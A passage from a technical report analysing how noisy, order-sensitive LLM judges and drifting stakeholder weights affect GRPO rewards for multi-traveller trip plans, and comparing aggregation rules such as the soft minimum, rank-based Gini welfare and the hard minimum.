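The researchers expanded each of five real group-travel queries into versions for two, three, five and eight travellers. For each version they built a high-quality, a medium-quality and a low-quality plan, which made 60 plans. The high-quality plans meet every firm requirement and serve the travellers evenly. The medium-quality plans contain one or two compromises, and the low-quality plans break firm requirements, include invented details or have impossible timings.

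The researchers then produced 55 rewordings of each plan, five of each of eleven kinds. Some changed the order in which the plan discusses the travellers, moved the passage about the worst-served traveller, or put the effect of a trade-off before its cause. Others changed only the phrasing, headings or bullet points. Fixed rules produced seven of the kinds. A language model wrote the other four from a structured record of the plan's facts, which was meant to stop it adding or dropping anything. Zheng and colleagues assume that a person would give all versions of a plan the same score, so they treat any variation in the judge's scores as error.

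Three judges (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored every version from 1 to 10. They also scored each original plan five times, which shows how much a judge's scores vary on identical input. All three ran at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next token. Gemini's scores were identical each time, while the other two judges' scores still varied.

The table gives the variance of the direct, holistic scores, pooled over the three judges.

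| Travellers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high quality, identical repeats | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Medium and high quality, rewordings | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Low quality, rewordings | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A variance of 1.10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about one point on the ten-point scale. With eight travellers, rewording caused 2.6 times as much variance in the better plans' scores as repetition did. The variance does not grow this way for the low-quality plans, probably because their scores bunch near the bottom of the scale and have little room to vary. Training with GRPO depends mostly on comparisons between decent plans, whose scores are the unstable ones.

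Gemini's score for one plan, for the trip from Xiamen to Fuzhou, went from 3.5 to 5.5 when only the order in which the plan discussed the three travellers changed. DeepSeek's scores for five such orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

Overall, the variance for the better plans grew by a factor of 1.87 between two and eight travellers, but the judges differed widely. On medium-quality plans, Gemini's variance rose from 0.25 to 1.67, while Qwen's fell from 0.59 to 0.46. Without Gemini, the pooled variance would grow by a factor of only about 1.3. Each judge saw just five plans per quality level and group size, so a few unusual plans could explain much of the pattern.

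Zheng and colleagues attribute the growth in variance to how a plan presents its stakeholders, but their breakdown by type of rewording supports this only modestly. With eight travellers, reversed explanations produced a variance of 0.93 and small formatting changes 0.52, as one would expect if the presentation of trade-offs were the cause. Yet ordinary paraphrase reached 0.84, and its variance grew almost as fast with group size as that of reversed explanations. Even the variance of identical repeats grew by a third.

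### Scoring the travellers separately

More structured scoring might make the judge steadier. The researchers compared five methods, using only Gemini so that all the variation would come from the rewordings:

- Direct scoring asks for one overall score.
- The rubric asks for scores on five quality criteria and combines them with fixed weights.
- The checklist asks yes-or-no questions, including three about each traveller's firm requirements, and a formula turns the answers into a score.
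- Per-traveller scoring asks for each traveller's utility and weight, and takes the weighted sum.
- The last method keeps those same utilities but replaces the judge's weights with equal ones.

Here is the variance across rewordings of medium- and high-quality plans.

| Method | 2 travellers | 3 | 5 | 8 | Growth from 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 3.50 |
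| Rubric | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| Checklist | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 | 2.01 |
| Per traveller, judge's weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.58 |
| Per traveller, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.20 |

Direct scoring was the steadiest method for two travellers but one of the least steady for eight. The checklist was the least steady for eight, even though it has more questions for larger groups. If a rewording flipped each answer independently, more questions should give a steadier total, so a rewording presumably flips several answers together.

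The last two rows use identical utilities, so they are the paper's main evidence about weights. Judge-set weights raise the growth from 1.20 to 1.58. But most of the absolute improvement over direct scoring came from asking about the travellers separately, which cut the variance at eight travellers from 1.57 to 0.96. Equal weights cut it further, to 0.72.

Drift also doesn't account for all of that last reduction. The researchers estimate that drift accounts for 5.3 per cent of the variance at eight travellers, which is about 0.05 of the 0.96, while the gap between the two rows is 0.24. Some of the remainder may arise because the judge's weights are unequal on average, so the score depends on fewer utilities and their errors cancel less. Some may arise because the judge's weights and utilities vary together. A cleaner test would freeze the judge's weights at their average values for each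 plan and compare the resulting scores with those from its shifting weights.

Low variance is also no proof of a good reward. A judge that gave every plan a 6 would have none.

### How far drift moves a score

To measure drift directly, Zheng and colleagues took each traveller's average weight over all rewordings of a plan and treated it as the judge's usual weight. The shift due to drift is then

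ΔR = Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)ûᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight the judge gave this time, w̄ᵢ is the usual weight and ûᵢ is the utility the judge assigned. The next table expresses the size of the shift as a percentage of σ, the standard deviation of the final scores across rewordings of one plan.

| Travellers | Average shift | 95th percentile | Drift's share of score variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
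| 3 | 9.4% | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 14.4% | 37.9% | 5.3% |

An average shift of 14 per cent is consistent with a 5 per cent share of the variance, because the two figures use different units. Variance is squared, and the square root of 0.053 is 0.23, so drift has a standard deviation of about 23 per cent of σ. The average size of a shift is normally somewhat smaller than the standard deviation, because a few large shifts raise the standard deviation more than the average.

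The percentages also need care because σ measures how much scores for the same plan vary. Zheng and colleagues treat it as comparable to the differences GRPO uses, but GRPO compares different plans, whose rewards may differ by much more or much less. At eight travellers, the distance between the most positive and most negative shift was 0.61 points, or 81 per cent of σ, so σ was about 0.75 points. The average shift was therefore about 0.11 points on the ten-point scale, and one shift in twenty exceeded 0.28 points. Errors of that size can reverse the order of two plans of similar quality, but not of a good plan and a bad one.

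Much larger shifts do occur. The paper works through one rewording of a plan for five travellers:

| Traveller | Usual weight | Weight this time | Change | Utility (1 to 10) | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.100 | −0.027 | 8 | −0.212 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.100 | −0.040 | 8 | −0.316 |
| 3 | 0.228 | 0.300 | +0.072 | 1 | +0.072 |
| 4 | 0.251 | 0.300 | +0.049 | 2 | +0.098 |
| 5 | 0.255 | 0.200 | −0.055 | 6 | −0.330 |

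The effects add up to −0.69, which lowers the score from about 4.4 to 3.7, even though no weight moved by more than 0.072. The drop is large because the judge moved weight from three fairly satisfied travellers to two very dissatisfied ones. If all five utilities had been equal, the score would not have changed, because the changes in weight always add up to zero.

This plan came from the high-quality band, whose plans are supposed to meet every firm requirement and serve people evenly. Utilities of 1 and 2 are surprising for such a plan, so the judge may have made estimation errors here too.

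### Where the variance comes from

A simple model separates these sources of error. Let wᵢ now be the weight the developer intends for stakeholder i, and uᵢ the true utility. The judge's implicit weight is off by ηᵢ and its estimate of the utility is off by δᵢ. Any other error in the score is ε. The judge's reward is then

R̂ = Σ(wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε.

Multiplying out the brackets gives

R̂ = Σwᵢuᵢ + Σwᵢδᵢ + Σηᵢuᵢ + Σηᵢδᵢ + ε.

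The first sum is the intended reward, which doesn't vary for a given plan. Zheng and colleagues assume that every error averages zero, that the three kinds of error are independent of one another, and that the δᵢ are independent between stakeholders. The variances then add:

Var(R̂) = Σwᵢ²Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σηᵢuᵢ) + ΣVar(ηᵢ)Var(δᵢ) + Var(ε).

The first term comes from estimation and the second from aggregation. The third is usually small because it is a product of two variances, and the fourth is the remaining noise. Better fact-checking of the plan can reduce the estimation term but does not change the aggregation term.

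One more assumption turns the aggregation term into a usable formula. Suppose that drift has the same variance v for every stakeholder and the same covariance c for every pair. (Statisticians call this exchangeability.) The intended weights add up to one and so do the judge's, so the drifts must add up to zero. A sum that is always zero has no variance, which means that

nv + n(n − 1)c = 0, and hence c = −v/(n − 1).

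In words, when one stakeholder gains weight, the others lose it evenly on average. Putting this covariance into the aggregation term gives

Var(Σηᵢuᵢ) = vΣuᵢ² − [v/(n − 1)] × [(Σuᵢ)² − Σuᵢ²] = [n²/(n − 1)] × v × D,

where D = (1/n)Σ(uᵢ − ū)² is the variance of the utilities across stakeholders, with ū as their mean. D measures dispersion. If either the drift or the dispersion is zero, the whole term vanishes.

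Drift in the judge's weights changes the reward more when the travellers' utilities are more dispersed. Plan P's utilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 have a D of 0.054, while plan Q's utilities of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.70 have a D of 0.0006. In the experiment, the standard deviation of the weights for three travellers averaged 6.6 per cent of their mean, which is 0.022 for a weight of one third. With that much drift, the formula gives P's reward a standard deviation of 0.011, about ten times Q's 0.001.

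P leads Q by 0.033 under equal weights, about three times the combined standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, drift alone would reverse the ranking of the two plans in about one in a thousand comparisons. With three times as much drift, the ranking would reverse about 15 per cent of the time. Drift of that size happens in the five-person case above, where the weights differed from their usual values by 20 to 32 per cent.

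### How often GRPO gets the sign right

A wrong reward does the most obvious harm when it changes the sign of an advantage, because training then discourages a response it should reinforce, or the reverse. Suppose that each reward in a group of G responses contains an independent error with variance s², drawn from a bell curve. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which also removes a small part of each error, leaving a variance of s²(1 − 1/G). Let SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, be the variance of the true rewards within the group divided by s². For a response whose true reward lies one standard deviation from the group's mean, Zheng and colleagues derive

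P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

With eight responses and an SNR of 1, GRPO pushes such a response in the right direction 86% of the time, even though the judge's errors are as large as the real differences between plans. The figure is 78% at an SNR of 0.5, 93% at 2 and 98% at 4.

Using a response one standard deviation from the mean makes the probability of a correct sign look somewhat too high, since most responses lie closer to the mean. At half that distance, the probability at an SNR of 1 drops to 0.70. Averaged over a whole group with normally distributed rewards, it is about 0.76. However, the formula counts every wrong sign as a full error, even though responses near the mean have small advantages and a wrong sign there usually does little damage.

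### Why drift cannot grow without limit

Zheng and colleagues also describe a more alarming limiting case, which they don't claim is typical. If the drift variance v and the dispersion D both stay constant as the number of stakeholders n grows, the factor n²/(n − 1) makes the aggregation term grow roughly in proportion to n. The SNR then shrinks towards zero, and the chance of a correct sign approaches one half.

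This cannot occur, as the following calculation shows. The calculation is original to this report and assumes only that the judge's weights are zero or more and add up to one.

1. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square. The average of a stakeholder's squared weight is therefore at most the average weight, wᵢ, and the variance of the weight is at most wᵢ − wᵢ².
2. Adding this up over all n stakeholders gives nv ≤ 1 − Σwᵢ².
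3. The right-hand side is largest when all the intended weights are equal, where it is 1 − 1/n. Hence v ≤ (n − 1)/n².
4. Multiplying by n²/(n − 1) and by D shows that the aggregation term is at most D.

The count factor cancels completely. The cap on v falls from 0.109 for eight stakeholders to 0.0099 for a hundred, so v cannot stay constant as n grows. The worst possible judge picks one stakeholder at random each time and gives that person all the weight. Its score is the utility of a randomly chosen person, which has variance D whatever the group's size. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, D never exceeds 0.25.

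The conclusion holds without exchangeability. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest utility, so its variance cannot exceed a quarter of the squared distance between them, however the weights change. The paper's appendix notes that the aggregation term stays bounded if v shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The condition on the weights guarantees that v shrinks this fast.

Suppose every candidate were as divisive as plan P, and the true rewards varied as much as they do among plans P, Q, S and T under equal weights. The variance of the rewards would be 0.015 and D would be 0.054, so drift could not lower the SNR below 0.28. With eight responses and no other sources of error, the chance of a correct sign would be at least 0.71 for any number of stakeholders.

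Large groups can still make training harder by weakening the signal. If the candidate plans affect each traveller independently, one person's gain tends to offset another's loss, so the average utility varies less from plan to plan as the group grows. The SNR may not fall, however, because drift in the weights can shrink too. When the weights fluctuate by a constant percentage of their mean, the aggregation term in the formula falls in proportion to 1/(n − 1).

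The measurements suggest something between these cases. A weight's typical fluctuation rose from 5.0 per cent of its mean with two travellers to 10.6 per cent with eight. But the average weight is a quarter as large in the bigger group, so the absolute fluctuation fell from about 0.025 to 0.013. With these figures, the formula gives an aggregation term of 0.25 per cent of D for two travellers and 0.16 per cent for eight. The measured shifts nevertheless grew, which the number of stakeholders does not explain by itself. Wider dispersion in larger groups could explain the growth, as could drift that falls mainly on travellers with very high or very low utilities.

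### Errors that move together

The decomposition assumes independence, which the experiment can partly test. Equal weights do not drift, and Gemini gives identical input identical scores, so nearly all the variance must come from estimation. If errors in different travellers' utilities were independent and equally large, averaging would reduce the variance from 0.60 with two travellers to 0.15 with eight, but it rose to 0.72. The relative fluctuation in the judge's utility scores fell from 24 to 18 per cent as groups grew, so the most likely explanation is that the errors are correlated. For example, a rewording that makes the plan sound more careful may raise everyone's score at once.

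Errors in the weights are probably also correlated with errors in the utilities. If a plan opens with a long account of how it lets traveller A down, the judge may lower A's utility and raise A's weight for the same reason. The two changes would reinforce each other, and the variance would include covariance terms that the formula leaves out.

Correlated errors can make training more reliable than Zheng and colleagues' formula implies. When an error raises or lowers every score in the group by the same amount, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. If the errors on any two responses have a correlation of 0.5 for this reason, the chance of a correct sign at an SNR of 1 rises from 0.86 to 0.93. Zheng and colleagues suggest that errors shared by responses to the same prompt make real training less reliable than their formula implies, but that doesn't hold for errors of this kind.

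Shared errors in the weights do not cancel in this way, because their effect depends on each plan's utilities. A judge that gives A a weight of 0.45 throughout a group will consistently rank Q above P. If the developer wanted equal weights, the ranking is wrong, and its consistency makes the mistake harder to notice.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) correct for noisy rewards by estimating how often a reward flips between right and wrong, then adjusting the training signal to compensate. They report accuracy gains of up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics. They also show that comparing responses within a group already dampens errors on individual responses. Their method suits tasks with a correct answer, but for a travel plan, nobody can count how often the judge's weights are wrong until someone decides what they should be.

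### Order and wording in other judging tasks

Studies have found similar sensitivity in single-user tasks, where the judge weighs quality criteria instead of people. The closest parallel to changing the order of travellers is changing the order of criteria. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six judges score stories and summaries on several criteria in one prompt, and varied the order of the criteria. The order affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and moved a criterion's average by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

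The same researchers tested whether the order of the score options affects the scores, for example when the description of a 5 comes before that of a 1. They compared a judge's scores under one fixed order with its average scores over a balanced set of orders. The top-scoring response out of four differed between the two for 15 to 41 per cent of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect.

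The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its scores. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated this effect from ordinary noise by giving 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, and repeating each instruction to measure how often a judge agreed with itself. When judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, agreement was 18 percentage points lower across the two wordings than across repeats of the same wording. For factual questions and choices between two texts, the drop was only 3 to 6 points. A holistic reward from 1 to 10 is also a rating, so it may be similarly sensitive to wording. In a much smaller test with two judges and ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions sometimes changed even the majority verdict over 20 trials.

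Identical requests can produce different ratings too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a test in which 12 judges gave overall ratings to single responses, ten times each. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most frequent score.

These experiments show that a judge's score depends on features of the prompt that should be irrelevant. None of them observed the weights, so the variation may come from how the judge estimates each person's utility, how it combines the utilities, or both. Only the per-traveller scores in the travel experiment link part of that variation to changes in the weights on people.

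### What averaging removes

An obvious response to a noisy judge is to ask it several times. If M calls have independent errors, the variance of their average is 1/M of the variance of a single call, and this applies to weight drift as well as to other noise. With enough calls, the score settles on a fixed value. When errors in the weights and utilities are independent and the utilities are right on average, that value is

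Σ E[ŵᵢ]uᵢ,

where E[ŵᵢ] is the average weight the judge gives stakeholder i. Nothing makes this equal to the weight the developer intended. Suppose the developer wants equal weights but the judge gives A 0.45 on average and splits the rest between B and C. The averaged scores approach 0.661 for P and 0.678 for Q, so Q wins, although P should. A single noisy call might at least have favoured P now and then. Averaging makes the wrong answer more dependable.

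Independent errors are also hard to get from one model. Gemini at temperature zero returns the same score every time, so repeating a call doesn't help. Varying the prompt works better. In the tests of score-option order, Xu and colleagues found that averaging over ten different orders brought the judges' scores closer to human ratings. Ten repeats in one order gave 8 per cent of that gain, three different orders gave 70 per cent, and five gave 87 per cent. Shuffling the order of the travellers between calls might reduce drift in a similar way, though these tests concerned quality criteria.

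Sampling repeatedly from one prompt does not replace varying the prompt. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled verdicts repeatedly from the same model and took a majority vote. Errors were correlated across samples, at between 0.66 and 0.97 depending on the model. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. One of the stronger judges changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and sampling more votes in a single order does not remove that kind of error.

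There is good evidence that judges have lasting priorities, which averaging would preserve. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness, then fitted the attribute weights that best predicted each judge's overall choices. Each judge's weights agreed closely when fitted on separate halves of the data, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86 per cent of the attribute comparisons in which both gave a definite answer. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how to combine the attributes, at least for attributes that concern quality.

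*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that a weighted sum of freelancers' characteristics explained 90 per cent of the variation in the scores that Gemini 2.0 gave them. Because the analysis used average scores, it shows the judge's usual weights but cannot show whether those weights change from call to call.

Using several different judges replaces one model's priorities with a mixture. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how far this helps. If the biases of k judges have a correlation of ρ, the panel removes bias about as well as

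k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1 independent ones in this respect, although their average has less than a third of one judge's random noise. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much independent information as two, and the best single judge did better than the whole panel.

Those panels were trying to match human verdicts. When they weigh people's interests, judges from different companies might share a bias, for example towards whoever has the most detailed profile, and there are no correct weights to check theirs against. A developer can also average only the weights. In tests with quality criteria, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Criteria Matter* that weights from a single request to a model did barely better than equal weights, while a method that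 averaged several requests did somewhat better. The developer can inspect such weights and reuse them for every candidate, which removes the drift within a group. The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose also fixes the weights before the judge sees any plan.

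## Can weights depend on the response without making the reward unreliable?

Weights can depend on the response if a fixed formula sets them. Weight drift makes the reward unreliable because a judge may weigh the travellers differently each time it scores the same plan. A formula that computes the weights from the utilities alone always gives the same weights, and so the same reward, for the same utilities. Traveller A may then count for more under plan P than under plan Q, but GRPO still compares two values of the same function. Zheng and colleagues do not analyse this case because they define the intended reward as a weighted sum with constant weights.

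A repeatable reward can still be a bad one. Three properties of the formula matter for training:

- monotonicity, which means that the reward never falls when one person gains and nobody loses
- continuity, which means that a tiny change in the utilities never makes the reward jump
- sensitivity to error, which is how far mistakes in the estimated utilities move the reward

Monotonicity is already a design requirement in some work on language model training. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists it among four properties that a GRPO reward should have, where the reward's components are quality criteria. *GTAlign* (2025) combines the user's welfare with the model's and requires the result to rise whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose. It uses the square root of the product of the two scores, which meets this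 requirement except when one score is zero.

The worked examples with travellers in this section are original to this report.

### A weighted mean that punishes improvement

A natural way to favour the worse-off is to give each person a weight that shrinks as their utility grows:

wᵢ = exp(−uᵢ/τ) / [exp(−u₁/τ) + … + exp(−uₙ/τ)], R = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ.

The positive number τ (unrelated to the threshold in the Inada transformation) controls how strongly the weights favour the worse-off. With τ = 0.1, a person whose utility is 0.1 below another's gets 2.7 times the other's weight.

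Suppose two travellers have utilities of 0.2 and 0.5, with weights of 0.953 and 0.047. The reward is 0.214. If a better plan raises the second traveller's utility from 0.5 to 0.9, the weights become 0.999 and 0.001, and the reward falls to 0.201 even though neither traveller is worse off.

The derivative of R shows why. When uᵢ rises slightly, R changes at the rate

wᵢ[1 − (uᵢ − R)/τ].

The 1 in the brackets is the direct benefit of the higher utility. The other term appears because raising a person's utility lowers their weight, which shifts the average towards people with lower utilities. Once uᵢ exceeds R by more than τ, the second effect is larger and the reward falls. In the example, the reward peaks at 0.228 when the second traveller has a utility of about 0.33. A perfect trip for that traveller gives a reward of 0.2003, hardly more than the 0.200 when both travellers have a utility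 of 0.2.

GRPO would reinforce this mistake. Plan P, with utilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80, gets a reward of 0.409. Plan V gives A the same 0.40 and B and C only 0.60 each, but it gets 0.443. If both plans were in one group, training would favour V, so the model could raise its reward by making the trip worse for B and C.

A larger τ removes the problem but defeats most of the scheme's purpose. If utilities range from 0 to 1, none can exceed R by more than 1, so the reward is monotone when τ is at least 1. But a person with a utility of 0 then gets at most 2.7 times the weight of a person with a utility of 1.

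Subtracting a penalty for inequality can fail in the same way. Suppose the reward is the mean utility minus λ times the standard deviation across people. With λ = 1.5, raising one person's utility from 0.5 to 0.9 while the other's stays at 0.2 lowers the reward from 0.125 to 0.025. With n people, this can happen whenever λ exceeds 1/√(n − 1), which is 1 for two people and about 0.38 for eight.

Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the exponentially weighted mean of an agent's estimates of how good each available action is, with weights that favoured high values instead of low ones. They built a two-state decision problem in which a standard learning algorithm using this mean never settled on stable estimates. This happened because the mean can enlarge differences between its inputs, and the algorithm keeps feeding its results back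 into its own estimates. GRPO doesn't feed rewards back into the travellers' utilities, so it avoids that instability, but the mean can still enlarge errors in those utilities.

### The soft minimum

Keeping the exponentials but combining them differently repairs the scheme. The soft minimum is

M(u) = −τ log[(exp(−u₁/τ) + … + exp(−uₙ/τ)) / n],

where log is the natural logarithm. On the change from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.9), it rises from 0.264 to 0.269. It also ranks plan P above plan V, by 0.508 to 0.486.

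The formula comes from a minimisation over weights. For any weights qᵢ that are zero or more and add up to one, consider the total

Σ qᵢuᵢ + τ Σ qᵢ log(nqᵢ).

The first part is an ordinary weighted sum. The second is τ times the divergence of the weights from equality (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), which is 0 for equal weights and reaches log n when one person has all the weight. Putting weight on the worst-off lowers the first part but raises the second. The best compromise follows in three steps:

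1. Some rearranging shows that the total equals M(u) + τ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/wᵢ), where the wᵢ are the exponential weights from the failed scheme.
2. The sum in this expression is the divergence of q from w. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of weights are identical.
3. The total is therefore lowest when q = w, and its lowest value is M(u).

The soft minimum uses the same weights as the failed scheme but adds a term that grows as the weights become more unequal. In the example, this term rises by more than the weighted mean falls.

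| Utilities | Weighted mean | Charge for unequal weights | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0.214 | 0.050 | 0.264 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.201 | 0.069 | 0.269 |

The derivation also explains why the soft minimum rises at exactly the rate wᵢ when uᵢ rises. A small gain for person i raises the weighted sum at that rate. It also slightly shifts the weights that minimise the total, but this has no first-order effect on the total because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its minimum. The failed scheme leaves out the charge, so its weights don't minimise the quantity it reports, and a shift in them does have a first-order effect on that quantity.

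This suggests a general test for weights that depend on utilities. Suppose the reward is the lowest total from a permitted set of weights, where each total is a weighted sum of utilities plus a penalty that depends only on the weights. If one person gains and nobody loses, every total rises or stays the same, so the reward cannot fall. If every estimated utility is within 0.05 of its true value, so is every total, and so is the reward. This limit on the error also guarantees that the reward is continuous.

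Asadi and Littman call the log formula "mellowmax" and prove directly that it has both properties. If two travellers have true utilities of 0.20 and 0.44 but the judge reports 0.15 and 0.49, the exponentially weighted mean falls by 0.059, more than the 0.05 error in each report, while the soft minimum falls by 0.045.

Random errors still affect the soft minimum more than they affect the mean, because the soft minimum relies heavily on one person's score. Under plan P with τ = 0.1, A's score has 98 per cent of the weight. If the judge's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.05 for each traveller, P's reward has a standard deviation of about 0.049, compared with 0.029 under the plain mean.

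### Choosing τ

The soft minimum approaches the mean as τ grows and the minimum as τ shrinks. Plan Q scores higher than plan P when τ is below about 0.83, and lower above that.

A developer can choose τ by deciding how much one person may lose for the sake of the others. If a plan serves n people equally, a change that lowers one person's utility by τ log n or more cannot raise the reward, however much the others gain. With τ = 0.1, that limit is 0.07 for two people, 0.11 for three and 0.21 for eight. Keeping the same protection in a larger group requires a lower τ.

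Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed this family for combining different people's reward models. They write α for −1/τ and also allow positive values, which favour the best-off. They state that this is the only family, up to transformations that preserve the ranking, that meets six conditions. Four are monotonicity, continuity, equal treatment of everyone and the Pigou-Dalton principle. The fifth is that a person who is equally well off under two responses doesn't influence which ranks higher. The sixth is that adding the same amount to everyone's utility leaves the ranking unchanged. Strictly, only negative values of α satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, since α = 0 gives the plain mean, which transfers don't change.

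Replacing the sixth condition with one about multiplying everyone's utility by the same factor gives the power means. Economists draw the same distinction. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) contrasts the Kolm-Pollak class, which includes the soft minimum, with the Kolm-Atkinson class, whose ranking stays the same when all values are multiplied by the same factor.

The choice between the two families therefore depends partly on how the judge is likely to err. If it gives every traveller 0.1 too much under every plan, all soft-minimum rewards rise by 0.1 and GRPO's advantages stay the same, but the Nash product could rank the plans differently. If the judge instead scales everyone's scores down by the same factor, the power means keep their ranking but the soft minimum may not, because τ is in the same units as the utilities and doesn't shrink with them. The soft minimum can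 also handle a utility of zero, which makes the Nash product zero regardless of the other utilities.

Park and colleagues also bound how far a policy trained on limited comparisons can fall short of the best one. Their proof relies on a constant that is finite only if each person's zero point is known. Like the guarantee of Zhong and colleagues, theirs therefore holds only if the zero points are fixed in advance. A judge that scores each traveller from 0 to 1 supplies zero points directly, though they may be wrong.

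### Weights that depend on rank

Another option is to attach the weights to positions instead of people. The rule sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and multiplies them by a fixed list of weights:

G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0.

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and u₍ₙ₎ the highest. Economists call this the generalised Gini welfare function. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a special case of the ordered weighted average, whose weights can be in any order.

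With three travellers and weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, plan P scores 0.625 and plan Q scores 0.675. The largest weight goes to the worst-off traveller, who is A under both plans but could differ from plan to plan in another group of candidates.

This change of weights doesn't make the reward jump, because two people swap positions only where their utilities are equal, and there it makes no difference who has which weight. The rule also passes the general test above, because G(u) is the lowest weighted sum that any assignment of the listed weights can give. G is therefore monotone and continuous, and its error is never larger than the biggest error in the utilities. If every weight is positive, any gain raises the reward.

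The weights have to decrease for this to work as a fairness rule. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that with positive, strictly decreasing weights, the function satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle. If two neighbouring positions have equal weights, a transfer between the people in them has no effect. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) studies the average welfare of a chosen worst-off share of the population, which a transfer affects only if it crosses the boundary of that share. For a group of five travellers, a developer could average the two lowest utilities. This would reduce the effect of an error in one score, but the reward would stay the same if utility moved between those two travellers or if only the other three gained.

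Directly minimising the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, is not equivalent. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) points out that the index divides by total utility, so minimising it can select an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody. For example, it selects utilities of (0.2, 0.2) over (0.2, 0.9).

The research on rank-based welfare cited here concerns ranking systems, policy choice and general reinforcement learning, not GRPO training of language models. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the welfare rule to each objective's expected return and argues that averaging the welfare of separate outcomes cannot guarantee fairness. Fan, Peng and colleagues do average the welfare of separate outcomes, which suits a single shared itinerary better.

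### The hard minimum

Using the minimum utility as the reward gives all the weight to the stakeholder with the lowest utility. The minimum is monotone and continuous, and its error never exceeds the largest error in the utilities. But when two stakeholders are tied for lowest, a small change in either utility can move all the weight from one to the other. If A has 0.50 and B has 0.51, only a gain to A raises the reward, yet an error of 0.02 in either score can shift all the weight to B.

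The reward stays continuous at the switch, and GRPO never needs the reward's derivative, so the sharp corner causes no mathematical difficulty. In practice, though, training ignores most of the available information. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared ways of combining rewards from demographic or national groups. They warn that the minimum discards every other group's reward at each step and that learning may stall once the worst-off group improves. Their own method sets weights from the training history. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also describes the minimum as potentially too conservative.

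Errors can also make the minimum favour the wrong person. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) trains for the worst-off group in a population, and its error analysis includes the probability of misidentifying that group. Even when each utility estimate is right on average, the minimum is biased downwards because it tends to select scores with negative errors.

This bias mainly affects equal plans. Plan S gives all three travellers a utility of 0.60. With independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.05, the lowest of its three scores averages 0.558. A plan with utilities of 0.57, 0.90 and 0.90 has a lower true minimum, but its lowest score averages 0.57 because errors almost never change who is worst off. On average, the noisy minimum therefore ranks the less equal plan higher, which is wrong by its own criterion. A soft minimum with τ = 0.1 underrates plan S by only about 0.008. It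 also ranks the less equal plan higher, but it makes that trade-off even without errors.

### Strict priority

A lexicographic rule ranks responses by one stakeholder's utility and uses the next stakeholder's only to break ties. The ordering is monotone but not continuous, since any gain to the first stakeholder, however small, outweighs any loss to the second. In 1954, Gérard Debreu showed that no single-number score can represent such an ordering when utilities vary continuously.

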